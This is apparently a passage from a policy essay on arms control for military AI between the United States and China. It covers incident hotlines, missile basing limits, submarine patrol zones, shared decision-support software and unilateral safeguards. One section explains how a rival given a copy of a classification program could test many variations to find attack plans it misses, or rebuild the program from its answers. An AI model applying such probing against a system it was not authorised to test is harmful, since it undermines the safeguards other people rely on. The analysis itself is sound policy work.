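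States could evade an incidents agreement by calling a deliberate provocation a software fault. They would also refuse to transmit signals from vehicles that depend on staying hidden, such as drones that shadow submarines. The agreement therefore works best for machines that both sides can see, and is less useful for the systems that threaten retaliatory forces, which their owners mostly want to hide.

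The Arms Control Association proposes a stricter binding rule that would require an autonomous weapon to deactivate itself if it lost radio contact with its human controllers. Since radio barely works under water, an armed drone that obeyed this rule could not follow a submarine for long. But a state could build drones that carry only sensors, argue that they are not weapons, and have a crewed ship or aircraft attack the submarine instead. A rival would also struggle to tell from the outside which rules a drone's software followed.

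Sisson and Jiang also propose red lines for cyberattacks. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear command networks or vital infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems on its own. Both ideas address the danger that a program might exceed its instructions or fall under a hacker's control. They would do little to calm a state that expects its rival's generals to order such an attack. A victim would also find it hard to tell who had started an attack, or whether a human had started it at all.

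Jiang's proposed military hotline for AI incidents would let one government tell the other that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating. AsiaOne also reports doubts from Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls after a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023. Freeman writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. An exchange of automated cyberattacks could be over in minutes, before anyone answered the hotline.

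Even a prompt message saying that an AI incident was an accident may not be believed. Suppose that nine in ten AI incidents are accidents, that a government always reports an accident as one, and that it also passes off half of its deliberate attacks as accidents. After such a message, the other government should raise its estimate that the incident was an accident from 90 per cent to about 95. In a crisis, when half of all incidents might be deliberate, the same message would raise the estimate from 50 to 67 per cent, so leaders who accepted it would still have a one in three chance of excusing an attack.

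Officials using a hotline also can't share information they don't have. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship in 2026 because of a chatbot's mistake, an American official on the hotline would have repeated the false accusation in good faith. The hotline would be more useful if both sides also had to send their evidence, but neither would want to reveal intercepted signals.

### Limits on missiles and submarine hunting

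A tracking program can't destroy anything by itself. Rivals that can't count each other's software could instead limit the weapons and vehicles that would act on its output, because those are much easier to see.

Rivals could agree to keep fast missiles away from each other's mobile launchers, since a launcher has less time to move if the missiles start close by. Such a limit would have to depend on flight time as well as distance. A cruise missile travelling at 900 kilometres an hour would take two hours to fly 1,800 kilometres, which a Pershing II could cover in about ten minutes. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, wherever they were based. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it, and China had never belonged to it.

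Satellites could detect most launchers that broke a basing limit, although a state might hide some in ordinary shipping containers or move the missiles onto ships and submarines. It could also fly launchers back into the region during a crisis. The limit would still be useful if the return took several days, because the rival would have time to disperse its own launchers and so would not need to keep them on alert all year. But suddenly returning the missiles would look very much like preparing for war.

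The United States would probably object that it needs missiles near China to defend Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan. In 2024 it sent a Typhon launcher, which can fire cruise missiles, to the Philippines, and China protested. China has a large force of conventional missiles on its own territory, so a limit that applied only to foreign bases would restrict the United States much more than China. A fair exchange might have to limit some of those Chinese missiles too.

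Rivals could also agree on patrol areas where they leave each other's missile submarines alone. The Soviet Union proposed such zones during the Cold War, but the United States refused and in the 1980s openly planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines in a war. The sensors a state already keeps in its home waters could help it check compliance, though a quiet attack submarine or a small drone might get past them.

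A patrol area also narrows the rival's search. In the earlier example, covering a whole ocean took more than 80,000 sensors, but a zone of one million square kilometres would need about 3,200. The submarines would be safer while the agreement lasted and easier to find if the rival broke it. The extra risk would be small for China and Russia, whose submarines already tend to stay near home. American submarines hide in the open ocean, so the United States would give up useful cover and get little protection in return.

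### Giving the rival a copy

A state could also share a decision-support program with its rival. If Chinese officers could run an American program that classifies military movements, they could check in advance whether it would classify a planned exercise as preparation for an attack. If it did, they could change the exercise or warn Washington. Sharing the program would help with misread signals but not with tracking. The logic is the same as in Schelling's example of a business partner who buys a padlock for the other.

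The rival could also use the copy to plan a real attack. Suppose the program wrongly classifies one attack plan in 10,000 as harmless. A rival that had to guess would almost certainly fail to find such a plan, but one that could test a million variations would find about 100. Giving the rival access to only the program's answers would reduce this risk only a little, because researchers have used a program's answers alone to build a good imitation of it. The owner could retrain the program to make the rival's imitation inaccurate, but the rival would then no longer know how the program would classify its exercises.

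The two sides might adjust better by sharing answers to a fixed set of questions. Each could describe 200 ordinary military events, such as a submarine leaving port or a bomber patrol, and ask how the other's software and officers would interpret them. Both might discover that something they considered routine looked threatening, but neither would learn enough to fool the other's software reliably. Although they couldn't verify the answers, each state would have some reason to answer honestly about harmless events, because it gains nothing if its rival keeps setting off false alarms.

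### What a state can do alone

A state that fears for its launchers can build decoys, harden its command posts or give its leaders more time to decide, all without trusting its rival or reaching an agreement with it. Its choice still matters to the rival. Either 100 more launchers or 300 convincing decoys could save a retaliatory force. The rival might resent the decoys if it saw through them, but unlike launchers, they wouldn't expose it to more warheads.

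A command system that can survive an attack also makes it safer to wait. In the earlier game based on Schelling's work, a rival's tracking software raised a state's loss from being struck while waiting from 100 to 140, and the state would then attack first if it was more than 50 per cent sure of being attacked. If better communications and spare command posts reduced that loss to 110, the state would attack first only if it was more than 67 per cent sure. This would make the rival safer too, even if it kept all its software.

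The state that adopts military AI can keep its reconnaissance drones away from a rival's missile bases during a crisis. It can also program its planning software to flag any proposed strike on a command post that might serve nuclear forces, and require a senior officer to review the strike. The rival can watch where the drones fly but can't see the software rule. Even if the rule doesn't reassure the rival, it is worth having because it would prevent some accidental strikes that could start a war neither side wants.

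If a state takes unilateral precautions without explaining them, a rival may mistake them for preparations to fire. Advance notice would help, and the planned memorandum between the American and Chinese armed forces could provide a way to give it.

### The case against restraint

Many American officials would say that restraint gives up an advantage. Asked in September about sharing AI with China, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." According to CBS News, he put the American lead at a year or more and said the country would not be "putting on brakes". Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to be ahead.

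Whether the advantage is worth keeping depends on how the rival responds. Suppose there is a 0.2 per cent chance each year of a deliberate nuclear war between the United States and China, and that software for tracking Chinese missiles would halve the damage to the United States. The software would then benefit Americans as much as cutting the yearly chance of war by 0.1 percentage points. But if fear of the software led China to launch on warning, and this added a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of a mistaken launch, the United States would be worse off. The chance of deliberate war would have to exceed 0.4 per cent a year before the software was worth having. The real threshold would be even higher, because the software could not find missiles that had already been launched on warning. If China would not change its plans, or would have moved to launch on warning anyway, the United States would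 be better off keeping the software.

The objection that limits would be impossible to verify is harder to answer. If a state can secretly break a limit on tracking programs, the limit will bind only the honest side, and each will suspect the other of cheating. An agreement that both sides believed in at first could even make matters worse, because a state that trusted it might stop building decoys and then find that its launchers had been exposed for years. The objection is much weaker against limits on missiles, patrols and the behaviour of ships, which states can observe.

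Military software also has more than one use. A program that finds China's nuclear launchers could also find the launchers that would fire conventional missiles at American ships. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. American commanders would not give up the ability to defend the fleet to reassure Beijing about its nuclear forces. They could promise to use the program only against conventional missiles, but Chinese planners would have no reason to rely on that promise during a war.

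China has its own reasons to resist limits. It has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, and Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) includes the argument that three-way nuclear negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic for now. Beijing also says that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, Washington tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Chinese officials could easily suspect that an American proposal to limit military AI was meant to preserve the American lead.

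Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* that the Shenzhen summit could at best begin a process leading to sustained negotiations. Talks on incidents and crisis communications have the best prospects, because neither side would have to reveal its software or give up a weapon. For the same reason, they would do little to ease China's fears about its mobile launchers.
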